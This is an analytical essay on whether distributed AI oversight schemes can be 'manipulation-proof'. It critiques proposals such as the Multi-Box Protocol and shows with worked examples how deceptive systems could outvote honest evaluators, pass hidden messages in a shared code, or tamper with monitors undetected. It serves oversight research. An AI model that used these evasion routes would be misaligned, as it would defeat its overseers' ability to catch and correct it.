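# "Manipulation-proof" AI oversight: the hidden assumption of detection, and how to test for it

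## What the claim says and where it comes from

AI oversight means checking what an AI system does and stopping or correcting it when it goes wrong. An *oversight scheme* is any arrangement of people, AI systems and rules for doing this. A *monitor* is a person, program or other AI within the scheme that observes the system and can raise an alarm. Some writers propose *distributed monitoring*, which uses many monitors so that nobody has to rely on any one of them alone. A few go further and claim that under the right scheme, a powerful AI could not deceive its overseers, or could not do so without somebody noticing at once. Such a scheme would be *manipulation-proof*.

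An AI deceives its overseers when its behaviour leads them to a false belief and serves some aim of the AI's other than informing them. An honest mistake can produce the same false belief, but it serves no such aim. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) uses a similar definition, in which a system induces false beliefs to secure outcomes that benefit it, and bases it on biologists' studies of deceptive signals among animals.

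Two numbers describe how well a monitor detects deception. The *miss rate* is the share of deceptive cases that raise no alarm, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of honest cases that raise one. Suppose an AI does 1,000 jobs and deceives its overseers in 10 of them. A monitor that flags 8 of those 10, along with 50 of the 990 honest jobs, has a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of about 5%. Only 8 of its 58 alarms are real, so most of the alarms a reviewer reads are false. A monitor that flags every job has a miss rate of zero but is useless, so a claim about one rate means little without the other.

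### Why set one AI to watch another

The newsletter Planned Obsolescence compares the situation to policing, where the police need cars once criminals have them. If AI makes fraud subtler, faster and more common, auditors will need AI to keep up.

AI agents already produce more activity than people can review. OpenAI runs an AI monitor over its internal coding agents, and IT Brief Australia reports that it covered tens of millions of sessions in five months. At five minutes a session, one person would need more than 800 working years to read twenty million of them. The monitor produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, which people could review. Many of these came from OpenAI staff deliberately provoking the agents. OpenAI also says that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. That is encouraging, but it does not give a miss rate, because the comparison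 covers only cases that someone had already noticed.

Other work is hard to check even in small amounts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that people may struggle to reconstruct the long chains of actions that agents carry out. It asks developers to log everything from tool calls to the plans an agent rejected, and someone must then read those logs.

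Planned Obsolescence calls dependence on AI monitors extremely precarious, partly because developers are likely to train all these systems in broadly similar ways, and misaligned systems (ones whose goals conflict with what people want) might cooperate against the people relying on them.

### Impossible, or visible at once

"Manipulation-proof" can mean that deception is impossible or that it is visible at once. A scheme can block deception without revealing the attempt, as a lock can with a burglar, or reveal the attempt without blocking it, as an alarm can. Papers that call a scheme manipulation-proof do not always specify which claim they are making.

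To show that a scheme makes deception impossible, an author has to show that it blocks every deceptive course open to the AI before an overseer relies on the false belief. The usual method is to have software enforce rules so that forbidden acts cannot go through. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes an economy of AI agents that make their own laws as programs on a public ledger. Before a law is enacted, a check compares it with a constitution that humans wrote, and the paper concludes that unconstitutional legislation is "impossible, not merely punishable". Even if the check works perfectly, it blocks only laws that break the constitution. That would prevent all deception only if every deception required such a law, but an agent can stay within the rules and misdescribe its work to its owner without any new law.

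Showing that deception is immediately visible does not require preventing it, but it does require showing that every instance raises an alarm, that the alarm comes soon enough to matter, and that honest behaviour seldom sets it off. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) makes a careful and much narrower claim, which is far easier to assess than a bare "visible". In its design, one component decides what agents may do, following recorded policy. The same inputs always yield the same decision, so an inspector can rerun old decisions, and if an attacker has taken over the component, its records will fail to reproduce. The paper says that this makes compromise detectable without preventing it, "provided the audit substrate is itself uncompromised". It does not promise that anyone will rerun the decisions promptly.

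### Four families of proposal

David Brin, a novelist and a physicist by training, put the case for rivalry in 2023, in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*. Soon, Brin argues, only AIs will be quick enough to catch other AIs cheating or lying, so people should set them to compete and reward them for informing on one another, perhaps with extra memory or processing power. Brin calls this reciprocal accountability and takes the model from courts, markets and science, where lawyers and experts expose each other's tricks. It needs separate AIs of roughly equal strength. Each would therefore keep a "Soul Kernel", an identifying core in one particular piece of hardware that others could query, and people and AIs could refuse to deal with any entity that lacked one. The essay does not claim that deception would become impossible: reciprocal accountability "never worked perfectly" among humans,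 and Brin does not know that it will work for AIs, only that nothing else can. (Eric Drexler, who argues that collusion among AIs is not inevitable, sketches a more orderly competition between specialised systems in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.)

A second family relies on shared records. A distributed ledger, or blockchain, is a database that many computers hold in common and extend only by agreement, so it is very hard for any one of them to change past entries. Carlson (2019), in *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology*, proposes recording AI systems' ethical rules, identities and component usage on such a ledger, with a "hack-free audit trail". Smart contracts, programs on the ledger that carry out an agreement automatically, would take over where AI develops too fast for people to intervene. Each generation of artificial general intelligence (AGI, here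 meaning AI that exceeds human abilities) could start up only after the existing generation had agreed to unlock the technology. Carlson reasons that an errant version seems fairly likely with a single AGI but "far less likely" with 500 competing to win that consensus. Carlson suggests calculating how the probability of someone hacking the ledger changes as the number of voting AGIs grows, but does not do the calculation.

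Carlson's treatment of deception is narrower than the word suggests. The scenarios in view are an AI that escapes, copies itself elsewhere and leaves a fake in its place, and the remedy is identity verification. An AI that tells its overseers something false under its own verified name would pass. The ledger can show that nobody has altered an entry since it went in, which is worth having, but it cannot show that the entry was true. Carlson also grants that the proposed moral rule, a ban on force and fraud, does not deal with an AI that simply persuades people extremely well. Ruan and Zhang are similarly open about the limits of their ledger. They measure what a person can inspect as the share of connections between services that the person can see, and the ledger raises this share to 1. What happens inside each service stays hidden, as does the agents' reasoning, and their argument for good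 collective behaviour assumes that most of the agents' owners are reasonable. (The Byzantine approach to AI safety belongs nearby: it borrows consensus rules from computer networks that must keep working although some members are faulty or hostile.)

Mutual deterrence is the looser idea, common on internet forums, that many powerful AIs would keep each other in check. *Preventing the apocalypse with power distribution theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines several AI "guardians" of comparable ability, which different organisations develop and train entirely separately. The guardians must agree on important actions, and if one defects, the others scrutinise it. A catastrophe would require more than half of them to turn harmful, hide this from the others and keep coordinating for a long time without setting off an alarm. According to the post, the scheme requires only that the guardians'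 failures are not perfectly correlated. That condition seems too weak to provide much safety, since failures that coincide 99 times in 100 also satisfy it. The author is not confident in the scheme either, and lists ways it could fail: guardians might arrive separately at the same goals, they might coordinate through a shared environment without exchanging messages, and the humans who settle their disputes might be easy to steer.

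Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make the clearest case that manipulation can be made impossible. They propose that software come with a mathematical proof that it meets a formal specification, and that hardware run only software whose proof passes a check. Finding such a proof may take great ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical; they point to a 300-line program that checks proofs for a large body of mathematics. The AI that produced the proof therefore need not be trustworthy. They write that anyone who wants to be sure an AGI never lies should impose that requirement and run only versions that provably obey it.

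The checking is the strong part of this argument. The difficulty is the specification, which they leave in human hands, with AI assistance. They remark that it is quite easy to specify formally that nobody gains access to a computer without valid credentials. "Never lies" is another matter, because it relates the system's statements to the facts and to what its listeners come to believe, and a proof can cover only as much of that as somebody has managed to write down. (*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025) joins proofs to mutual checking, with isolated superintelligences that judge each other's proofs of alignment.)

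### Why spreading the work appeals

A single bug, bribe or clever lie defeats a scheme that relies on one monitor. With many monitors, an attacker has to defeat several, and the others can keep working if one breaks. Carlson cites the mathematician John von Neumann's work on building a reliable machine from unreliable parts, which used redundancy in the same way.

The idea is also familiar from politics and business. Constitutions separate powers and companies hire outside auditors without assuming that the people involved are virtuous. Brin, the LessWrong post, and Ruan and Zhang all appeal to such institutions, which are a reasonable place to look for ideas. But these institutions have a long record of only partial success. Plenty of audited companies have turned out to be frauds, and the LessWrong post says that checks and balances make irreversible catastrophes harder but don't prevent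 bad outcomes. The comparison gives some reason to expect that distributed oversight would reduce deception, but no reason to expect a miss rate of zero.

### What "manipulation-proof" means in voting theory

The term already has an exact meaning in the study of elections. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, a handbook chapter, uses "manipulation" as a technical term for misreporting one's preferences strategically. Take a rule $f$ that turns the voters' rankings of the candidates into a single winner. Write $P_i$ for voter $i$'s true ranking, $P'_i$ for any other ranking she could submit, and $P_{-i}$ for everybody else's ballots. The rule is manipulation-proof, or *strategy-proof*, if

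$$f(P_i, P_{-i}) \succeq_i f(P'_i, P_{-i})$$

for every voter, every true ranking, every false one and every combination of other ballots, where $\succeq_i$ means "is at least as good in voter $i$'s eyes as". In words, no single voter ever gets a result she prefers by misreporting.

For instance, three colleagues want the office at 18, 20 and 22 degrees. If they set the thermostat to the average of their requests, the one who wants 18 can ask for 12 and get exactly 18 instead of 20. If they use the middle request, asking for 12 still gives her 20, and asking for more than 20 makes the office even warmer. The middle-request rule is strategy-proof, at least when everyone wants the temperature as close as possible to a favourite value.

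Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and independently Satterthwaite (1974), in *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions* (the journal article followed in 1975), proved that when at least three candidates can win and voters may rank them in any order, the only strategy-proof rules that don't involve chance are dictatorships, in which one fixed voter always decides the winner. The field that gave the term its exact meaning is therefore best known for showing that few voting rules can satisfy it.

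Even a rule that meets the definition offers less than AI oversight needs, because the definition covers one person misreporting alone, not groups. A sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid is strategy-proof in the corresponding sense. Suppose Ann values a painting at 100, Bob at 90, and nobody else at more than 20. If everyone bids honestly, Ann wins and pays 90. If Bob agrees to stay out for a payment of 30, Ann pays at most 20 to the seller and 30 to Bob, and both come out ahead at the seller's expense.

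The definition also doesn't cover facts that nobody can observe. A voter reports her own preferences, which the theory assumes she knows, but a monitor has to report whether another system is deceiving people. Even a monitor with every incentive to be honest may miss deception and report that all is well, because nothing it could observe showed otherwise.

### Five links

The claim that a scheme makes deception visible at once is sound only if five conditions all hold. The deception must leave a *trace*, some difference in what the monitors can observe. *Recognition* means that a monitor identifies that difference as deception. Any one monitor will sometimes fail at this, so the monitors need enough *independence* that they do not all fail on the same case. A monitor that recognises deception must give an *honest report*. Someone must then take *timely action*, before the harm is done. Schemes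 that block deception also need most of these conditions, because they have to distinguish a deceptive act from an honest one before they can block it.

Records help mainly with the trace, and even there, monitoring is only as strong as the logs available to it, according to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026). *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) audited 63 publicly available artifacts from the infrastructure around AI agents and found that traces were far easier to inspect than the independence of the checkers or the means of recovery. The audit covers only what companies make public, so better controls may exist that it could not examine. Still, an outsider judging a scheme will usually find most of the evidence about the trace and little about the checkers' independence or recovery.

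Expense fraud shows how each link can fail even if the others don't. Suppose a company has five auditors and an employee, Martin, who cheats on his expenses.

Martin takes his brother to dinner and claims it as a client dinner. The receipt looks the same as one from a real client dinner, so neither five auditors nor fifty would see anything wrong. A phone call to the client might settle it, but that would add a new source of observations (a *channel*) rather than another auditor.

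Next he forges a receipt, dated to a Monday, from a restaurant that closes on Mondays. The evidence is now on paper in front of all five, but nobody thinks to look up the opening hours.

Then Martin gets lazy and submits crude forgeries. Any of the auditors would spot one at a glance if they looked at it, but they all learned from the same checklist to skip claims under 50 euros, and he claims 48 at a time. A sixth auditor with the same training would skip his claims too.

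Suppose instead that several auditors catch him in different ways. Each of them pads their own mileage claims and suspects that Martin knows. They all keep quiet without having discussed it.

Or they report him the same afternoon, and the report sits in the finance director's inbox for three weeks. By then the company has paid the claims, and Martin has resigned and moved abroad.

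## How a proof can assume its own conclusion

Some papers support their claims about oversight with a theorem. A valid proof guarantees its conclusion only where its premises hold, so a reader who accepts the mathematics still has to ask whether the premises hold and how anyone could find out. In proofs about catching deceivers, the premises about how deceivers behave need the most scrutiny.

### Conditional and circular guarantees

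A *conditional guarantee* has premises that somebody can check without first knowing whether the scheme works. Cryptography relies on such guarantees. A typical proof shows that anyone who could break a code could also solve a mathematical problem, such as factoring very large numbers, which mathematicians can study without looking at the code. Goldwasser and Kalai (2015) argue in *Cryptographic Assumptions* that an assumption should be independent of the construction it supports, and they criticize some newer assumptions in their field for being hard to separate from the constructions that use them.

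A *circular guarantee* lacks that independence. One of its premises is that deceivers stand out, though it may be worded differently, and its conclusion is that a scheme that looks for whoever stands out will find them.

*Corruption Detection on Networks* (Alon, Mossel and Pemantle, 2015) gives a conditional guarantee about mutual monitoring. In its model, members of a network report whether their neighbours are truthful or corrupt. Truthful members always report correctly, while corrupt members may report anything and may coordinate. If the truthful outnumber the corrupt and the network is well enough connected, the reports are enough to classify nearly everyone correctly, even though each member audits only a limited number of others.

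Alon and colleagues also show what goes wrong without those premises. Suppose ten members split into two camps of five, and each camp vouches for itself and denounces the other. The reports look the same whichever camp is truthful, so no method can use them to determine which one is. In a badly connected network, it may be impossible to identify even one truthful member with certainty, even when 99% of members are truthful.

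The theorem relies on a strong assumption that truthful members recognise corruption, which may well be false in AI oversight. But this assumption concerns the honest monitors, whose accuracy testers can measure, and the theorem places no restrictions on the corrupt ones.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) offers a different conditional guarantee, for AI models that answer questions whose answers nobody can mark. Its method, peer prediction, scores a model's answer by how much it helps a separate "expert" model predict what other models answered. The paper proves that if everyone starts with the same expectations about how the answers relate, honest answering is an equilibrium, meaning no model gains by being the only one to deviate. It calls the shared expectations unrealistic, and proves an approximate version for large, varied groups whose expectations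 differ within limits. Like strategy-proofness, the guarantee does not cover groups that deviate together, but its premises can be inspected.

Such inspection can show that a scheme fails. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI tools for research in economic theory, reports an attempt to use peer prediction to make graders honest. The method needs a statistical link between what graders observe and the quantity used to score them. In the attempted design the two were independent by construction, so a grader could not score higher by being honest, and the tool's internal reviewer rejected the design.

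It can be hard to tell a conditional proof from a circular one, because the premises of every valid deduction already contain its conclusion. In *A Mechanically Assisted Examination of Vacuity and Question Begging*, Rushby (2020) tries to make the distinction more precise by using proof-checking software on modern versions of Anselm's medieval argument for the existence of God. Rushby says a premise begs the question *strictly* if it is equivalent to the conclusion given the other premises, *weakly* if the equivalence requires a small and plausible addition to those premises, and *indirectly* if it supplies exactly what a key step needs while everything leading up to that step is routine.

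In each case, it may be impossible to accept the premise without already believing the conclusion. The tests only find premises that might have this problem, so a person has to judge each one. Begging the question doesn't make a proof invalid, so a proof checker won't catch it.

### A three-step check

A reader can look for circularity in an oversight proof without any software:

1. List every premise about what dishonest systems do, including any that sit inside a definition or an informal remark.
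2. Negate one of them and keep the rest.
3. Look for a *countermodel*, a described case in which the remaining premises hold and the conclusion is false.

Then put the premise back and move on to the next.

Finding a countermodel does not by itself show that a proof is circular. The two camps of five are a countermodel to Alon and colleagues' theorem once the assumption of a truthful majority is dropped, but they show only that the theorem needs that assumption. Whether the proof is circular depends on what the deceivers in the countermodel do. If they have to do something strange, or something testers could rule out beforehand, the premise may be a reasonable condition. If they only do what any competent deceiver would do, the premise assumes what the proof was meant to show.

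### The Multi-Box Protocol

*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, which Avraham Yair Negozio posted in November 2025, is a good paper to try this on because it states its theorem and premises in full. Negozio imagines a time when people can build superintelligences, AI systems that surpass every human in all cognitive respects. People would put several very different ones into separate "boxes", where they could not communicate with humans or directly with each other. Each system would be released once it had modified itself to be aligned and proved this to the others. No human would check the proofs, because they might be too hard for people to follow and a superintelligence might trick a human checker.

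The boxed systems act only through a shared interface that keeps a record. A system can submit a proof of its own alignment in ordinary language, and external monitors attach a description of the system's current hardware and software. It can also ask to modify itself, or it can report a hidden message in another system's submission. The other systems can all read each item, and they accept or reject it without seeing each other's verdicts, so they cannot simply copy.

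A system gains *reputation* for correct verdicts and loses it for incorrect ones. To leave its box, it needs a high reputation, and several other high-reputation systems must have validated its proof. The protocol treats a verdict as correct if it matches the majority vote of the *consistent group*, the largest set of systems in which every pair agrees on at least a certain share of the items. This vote therefore determines which proofs are valid, whose reputation rises, and which systems the protocol terminates for hiding messages.

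Negozio explains the idea with a familiar story. Some students miss an exam and blame a flat tyre. The professor separates them and asks each one which tyre it was. Students who are telling the truth will give the same answer, but liars who forgot to agree on a tyre beforehand probably won't.

The theorem makes this precise. Suppose that $n$ systems judge $m$ items, each with a correct verdict. An honest system $i$ gives the correct verdict except for random errors, which it makes with some probability $\varepsilon_i$ below 1/2, independently of the other honest systems and from item to item. Two honest systems agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability

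$$(1-\varepsilon_i)(1-\varepsilon_j) + \varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j,$$

which is always more than 1/2. Let $\mu$ be the lowest value of this for any honest pair. Choose a margin $\gamma$ smaller than half the gap between $\mu$ and 1/2, and set the threshold for the group anywhere between $1/2+\gamma$ and $\mu-\gamma$. Then, with probability at least

$$1 - 2\binom{n}{2}e^{-2m\gamma^2},$$

the consistent group consists of all the honest systems and no others. The binomial coefficient is the number of pairs. The exponential comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average over $m$ independent trials strays from its expected value. With ten systems, 500 items and a margin of 0.1, the chance of failure is at most 0.4%.

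This result is surprisingly strong because it requires only two honest systems, however many dishonest ones there are. Yet Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, point out that when honest raters are in the minority, dishonest ones can copy the pattern of the honest ratings and shuffle which items it applies to. Nobody can then tell the two groups apart without some ratings from a trusted source. The Multi-Box Protocol has no trusted source, so its premises must somehow prevent the dishonest systems from doing this.

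### Agreement at exactly one half

Negozio stops them by assuming that if at least one member of a pair is not honest, the two agree on each item with probability exactly 1/2, independently across items.

The threshold is always above 1/2, so every such pair falls below it, apart from sampling noise. This is what the theorem was supposed to prove about dishonest systems. The rest of the proof is a routine use of Hoeffding's inequality and a count of pairs. By Rushby's criteria, this looks like indirect begging of the question. It isn't strict begging, because the conclusion requires only that these pairs agree less often than the threshold, and the premise is stronger than that.

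The assumption is so strong that it rules out a system that always lies. An honest evaluator with a 10% error rate and a liar that always gives the wrong verdict agree only when the honest one is wrong, which is 10% of the time rather than 50%. Two such liars always agree. If six of the ten systems are such liars, they form the largest consistent group, and the protocol accepts all their false verdicts as true.

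So which dishonest systems does the premise allow? Suppose that a dishonest system gives the correct verdict on some item with probability $q$, and that its errors are independent of those of an honest system with error rate $\varepsilon$. The two agree with probability

$$q(1-\varepsilon) + (1-q)\varepsilon = \varepsilon + q(1-2\varepsilon).$$

This equals 1/2 only if $q = 1/2$. A dishonest system that works independently of the honest ones must therefore have exactly a 1/2 chance of being right on each item. The theorem does show how to separate honest judges from random guessers. But a system that guesses every verdict at random isn't pursuing any aim by doing so, so it isn't deceiving anyone in the ordinary sense.

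### Ten evaluators

Lying constantly is also foolish, so the next example uses a more plausible kind of dishonesty. It keeps the theorem's other premises but drops the one about agreement at one half. There are ten evaluators. Four are honest, each with an independent error rate of 10%. The other six share one mistaken standard. They might, for example, accept any alignment proof that covers how a system behaves when observed, even if it omits how the system behaves when unobserved. This standard leads all six to the same wrong verdict on 5% of the items, and they judge the other 95% correctly.

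| Pair | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two honest evaluators | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.82 |
| One honest evaluator and one of the six | 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 | 0.86 |
| Two of the six | same verdict on every item | 1.00 |

The theorem permits a threshold of 0.65. Every pair clears it, so all ten evaluators form one consistent group. On the items where the shared standard gives the wrong verdict, the six outvote the four, and the protocol records that verdict as correct. If those items are flawed alignment proofs, they matter most, because accepting them can let misaligned systems out.

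A stricter threshold makes the result worse. Between 0.82 and 0.86, the honest evaluators no longer agree with each other often enough to meet the threshold, and the largest group is the six plus one honest evaluator. Above 0.86, only the six remain. Collecting more items doesn't help, because a larger sample only makes the protocol more likely to select the same wrong group.

The reputation scores also penalize the wrong evaluators. The honest four keep losing reputation because they match the official answer only 86% of the time, while the six match it every time and never lose any.

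The same thing happens with other numbers. If the six go wrong on a share $d$ of the items, and honest evaluators err at rate $\varepsilon$, then a mixed pair's agreement exceeds an honest pair's by $(\varepsilon - d)(1 - 2\varepsilon)$. This is positive whenever $d$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$, so an evaluator that lies less often than honest evaluators make mistakes looks more reliable than they do.

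If superintelligences made very few honest mistakes, the protocol could separate the camps, but it would then pick the six because they are the larger camp. With an honest error rate of 0.1%, honest pairs would agree 99.8% of the time and mixed pairs only about 95%, so a threshold of 97% would separate the camps.

The case is the same whether the six sincerely hold the mistaken standard or apply it because it will let them out. They also never exchange a message.

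### The author's defence

Negozio bases the figure of one half on three conditions. The systems cannot communicate or see each other's verdicts, so they cannot arrange to tell the same lie. None starts with unrestricted use of a large memory, because it might use that memory to simulate the others and work out how they will vote. And the systems are "significantly different", so they have no common habits to rely on.

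The paper also considers systems that quietly adopt their own convenient definition of "alignment". Negozio argues that there are infinitely many false definitions and only one true definition, which is fixed by how people ordinarily use the word. Negozio concludes that, without communication, the true definition is the only *Schelling point*, a choice separate parties can converge on because each expects the others to make it. Negozio also conjectures that the opinions of intelligent agents converge to the truth as their intelligence grows without limit.

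The protocol also gives an "extremely large" amount of reputation to a system that reports a genuine hidden message, and it terminates the sender at once. After the first release, a system that has already been released audits the record before another may leave. Operators could also run several copies of the whole process in parallel and release nothing until each has produced a candidate and the candidates have all audited one another. Negozio reasons that one aligned candidate would then be enough to block the rest.

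The paper states openly that creating superintelligences, making them diverse and physically containing them are out of scope, and that keeping many boxed systems raises the overall risk that at least one escapes. It also labels the premise about one half as an assumption and gives the intuition behind it, so a reader can find it easily.

The premise does not follow even from perfect isolation and unlimited diversity. Isolation might make the systems' random errors independent, but it can't reduce how often the systems agree to one half. Two strangers in separate rooms will agree on most easy questions, and someone who lies about one thing in twenty will agree with honest people about most of the other nineteen.

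The tyre story also fits this protocol less well than it first appears to. Two liars can easily name different tyres because a car has four. The boxed systems can only accept or reject, so each item has one wrong answer, and any two systems that get the same item wrong must agree. There are infinitely many false definitions of alignment, but two systems with quite different ones could still accept the same flawed proof.

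Diversity would help if it meant that the systems rarely made the same mistake, but different designs or training data would not be enough to show that. Experiments with current AI judges have found that their errors are correlated. The conjecture about convergence also concerns only what intelligent systems believe, but a system can accept a proof that it knows is flawed.

I think the parallel runs are the most valuable addition, because one dissenting auditor can stop a release. But they only work if at least one of the candidates is aligned and able to see the flaw.

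### "Undetected means unreceived"

The three-step check covers informal remarks as well as numbered assumptions. In one such remark, Negozio sets aside covert messages that escape detection on the ground that "undetected means unreceived, and unreceived signals cannot support collusion."

This is true if "undetected" means that no system noticed the message, including the one it was meant for. But the protocol acts only on messages that a system reports and the consistent group confirms. If the recipient reads the message and doesn't report it, the message has arrived undetected. The remark supports the argument only if every other system can read the message as well as its intended recipient can, and people use codes to prevent exactly that. Two systems that had learned a common code from similar training data could pass messages inside proofs that looked ordinary to the rest.

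The rewards are a better answer. A sender has to trust that the recipient won't report it to gain reputation, much as gang members have to trust each other when the police offer immunity to the first one who talks. That could deter a good deal of collusion. How much depends on the size of the rewards, which the paper leaves undetermined, and on whether the consistent group is honest enough to confirm a true report. Negozio also says the paper does not attempt to fully characterise how much information such hidden channels could carry.

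### Repairing the theorem

The smallest repair is to assume that any pair with a dishonest member agrees with probability at most $b$, rather than exactly 1/2, where $b$ is lower than $\mu$, the lowest agreement rate for an honest pair. The same proof then works with a threshold between $b$ and $\mu$ and a smaller margin. This version covers the constant liar as long as no other liar agrees with it too often. It still excludes the ten-evaluator case, where the mixed pairs agree more often than the honest ones, so its premise would fail against a careful deceiver.

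A bound on shared error is more useful if the goal is only to get the vote right, not to identify the honest evaluators. Suppose that all ten evaluators vote, that at most three can share an error on the same item, and that the other seven err independently 10% of the time. The protocol rejects ties, so a flawed proof needs six votes to pass. If three evaluators share an error, at least three of the other seven must also err for the proof to pass, and the chance of that is about 2.6%. The chance rises to 11% if four evaluators share the error and 41% if five do, and if six do, the flawed proof always passes.

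That is a conditional guarantee. Its premise bounds how many evaluators can fail together, whatever the cause. Testers could look for violations by inserting proofs with known flaws and counting how many evaluators accept each one. They could refute the bound this way but not prove it, because the next flawed proof might be of a kind that nobody thought to insert.

Steinhardt and colleagues go further and prove a theorem that assumes nothing about how dishonest raters behave. The unreliable raters can be a majority, collude, and know exactly how the reliable raters behave. The theorem does assume that the reliable raters make independent errors and rank items roughly as the project manager would. The reliable raters then form one large cluster with similar ratings. If they make up a fraction $\alpha$ of all raters, there can be at most $1/\alpha$ separate clusters of that size, so the manager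 can rate a small random sample of items and see which cluster matches best.

The number of items the manager has to rate does not grow with the number of raters, but it grows quickly with the accuracy required. Ignoring logarithmic factors, making the permitted error ten times smaller takes 100 times as many ratings from the manager and 10,000 times as many from each rater. The guarantee also concerns average quality, so a very good selection on average can still include a few terrible items. This is much less tolerable when releasing superintelligences than when reviewing products.

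Both repairs would also bring back the need for a person who can tell a good proof from a bad one, which the Multi-Box Protocol set out to avoid. Negozio's reasons for leaving people out are serious, and neither repair answers them. Perhaps people could judge easier proofs and hope that the results carry over to the hard ones, but that assumption would need checking too.

### Circular arguments in safety cases

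Engineers who build aircraft systems or nuclear facilities often have to write a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe to operate. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) sorted 33 fallacies that can occur in these arguments into eight categories. The first category is circular reasoning. They call an argument circular if it reasserts its claim as a premise or defines a key term so that the claim becomes trivially true. They suggest that a reviewer might check an argument for circularity before asking whether its premises are relevant.

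The premise about one half is close to the first form. Anyone who tries to rescue the protocol by appealing to diversity risks the second. If "significantly different" means "does not make the same mistakes", then diverse systems don't make the same mistakes by definition, and we learn nothing about any real set of systems.

Two more of their fallacies matter here. *Arguing from ignorance* means treating a lack of evidence against a claim as support for it, without searching thoroughly for such evidence. "Undetected means unreceived" comes close to doing this. *Fallacious composition* means inferring that a whole system has a property because its parts do, while ignoring how the parts interact. The reviewers found an example in a preliminary safety case for European airspace, which relied on the safety of each region without considering what happens when controllers hand an aircraft from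 one region to the next. Inferring that a network of monitors must be reliable because each monitor is reliable would be the same mistake.

Greenwell and colleagues developed the list partly from three real safety cases, which two of them reviewed separately. They settled on 29 instances of faulty reasoning in a case for flying aircraft closer together vertically, 14 in the airspace case and 2 in a case for burying radioactive waste in Switzerland. They classified none as circular. The most common problem in the first case was evidence irrelevant to the claim it was meant to support, although most of those instances repeated a single inference. Three cases are too few to show how common circularity is, and a premise that restates the conclusion in different words is easy to miss.

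The two reviewers also differed a lot. In the first case, one flagged 15 problems and the other 18, but only four were the same, partly because one reviewer stopped marking repeats. A second reader would be useful when checking the premises of an oversight proof.

Such reviews take time and expensive expertise, and Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, want software to help. Rushby's work shows that, for fully formal proofs, software can already do some of the searching for suspicious premises. A person still has to decide whether anyone could have reason to believe such a premise independently of the conclusion.

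## What a set of monitors can tell apart

Nobody can tell a good alignment proof from a bad one, or Martin's dinner receipt from an honest one, unless the two look different in some way. We can state this limit mathematically and use it to work out when an extra monitor helps and how much a deceptive AI can hide.

### Same observation, same verdict

Two situations are *indistinguishable* to a monitor if they give it the same observation. It has only that observation to go on, so it has to treat them alike. If it flags Martin's receipt, it also flags every honest receipt that looks the same.

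Guessing doesn't solve this problem. A monitor that flags such receipts at random 30% of the time misses 70% of the false claims and flags 30% of the honest ones. Whatever percentage it uses, its miss rate and false alarm rate add up to 100%, as they would if it never looked at the receipts.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, builds a theory of AI evaluation on this limit. Write $P(s)$ for what a monitor perceives in situation $s$, and $g$ for the rule that turns its perception into a verdict. If $P(s) = P(s')$, then

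$$g(P(s)) = g(P(s'))$$

for every rule $g$, however sophisticated. Mahran counts a detail that a monitor overlooks as one it does not perceive, so better prompting or training can improve $P$. But no improvement will separate two receipts that are identical down to the last pixel.

### Partitions and joins

A monitor in effect sorts all possible situations into *cells*, each made up of situations it can't tell apart. This sorting is the monitor's *partition*. One partition *refines* another if it draws every distinction the other draws, and perhaps more.

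Mahran gives the example of a judge marking worked solutions. The reasoning is either valid or flawed and the final answer is a digit from 0 to 9, which makes 20 possible solutions. A judge that reads only the final answer sorts them into ten cells, each holding one valid and one flawed solution. A longer marking guide doesn't change these cells if it still covers only the final answer. A judge that reads only the reasoning sorts the solutions into two cells of ten. Neither partition refines the other, but someone who combines the two judges' observations can distinguish all 20 solutions.

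The combined partition is called the *join*. It separates two situations whenever at least one member of the set does. A new monitor therefore adds to what the set can tell apart exactly when it separates a pair that no existing member separates. Fifty copies of the judge that reads answers still have the same ten cells. (Their votes might average out random slips, but the join does not measure that.)

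This *join criterion* treats all pairs of situations equally, but only some matter for catching deception. A monitor that distinguishes French from Spanish might separate a huge number of new pairs without separating a single deceptive reply from an honest one. The monitors' outputs reveal a deceptive situation only if, for each honest situation, at least one monitor gives a different output than it gives for the deceptive one.

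### A light with two switches

A monitor can still be worth having even if it adds no new distinctions. For example, a staircase might have a switch at each end and a light that is on exactly when the switches are in different positions. Three cameras watch the two switches and the light.

| Situation | Camera 1: downstairs switch | Camera 2: upstairs switch | Camera 3: light |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | down | down | off |
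| b | down | up | on |
| c | up | down | on |
| d | up | up | off |

Camera 1 separates a and b from c and d, camera 2 separates a and c from b and d, and camera 3 separates a and d from b and c. Any two cameras together distinguish all four situations, so by the join criterion the third adds no further distinctions.

Suppose somebody on the stairs can make camera 1 show whatever they like. Both switches are down, which is situation a, but camera 1 shows the downstairs switch up. An overseer with only cameras 1 and 2 sees "up, down" and concludes the situation is c. If she also has camera 3, she sees "up, down, off". No situation produces that combination, so she knows something is wrong.

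If she knows that only camera 1 can be tampered with, she can ignore it and work out from the other two that the situation is a. Otherwise it could be a with camera 1 faked, d with camera 2 faked or c with camera 3 faked, and she can't tell which. Somebody who controls two cameras can fake a consistent set of readings without her noticing. Computers use the same kind of check when they store a *parity bit*, an extra digit that carries no new information but reveals a change in any single digit.

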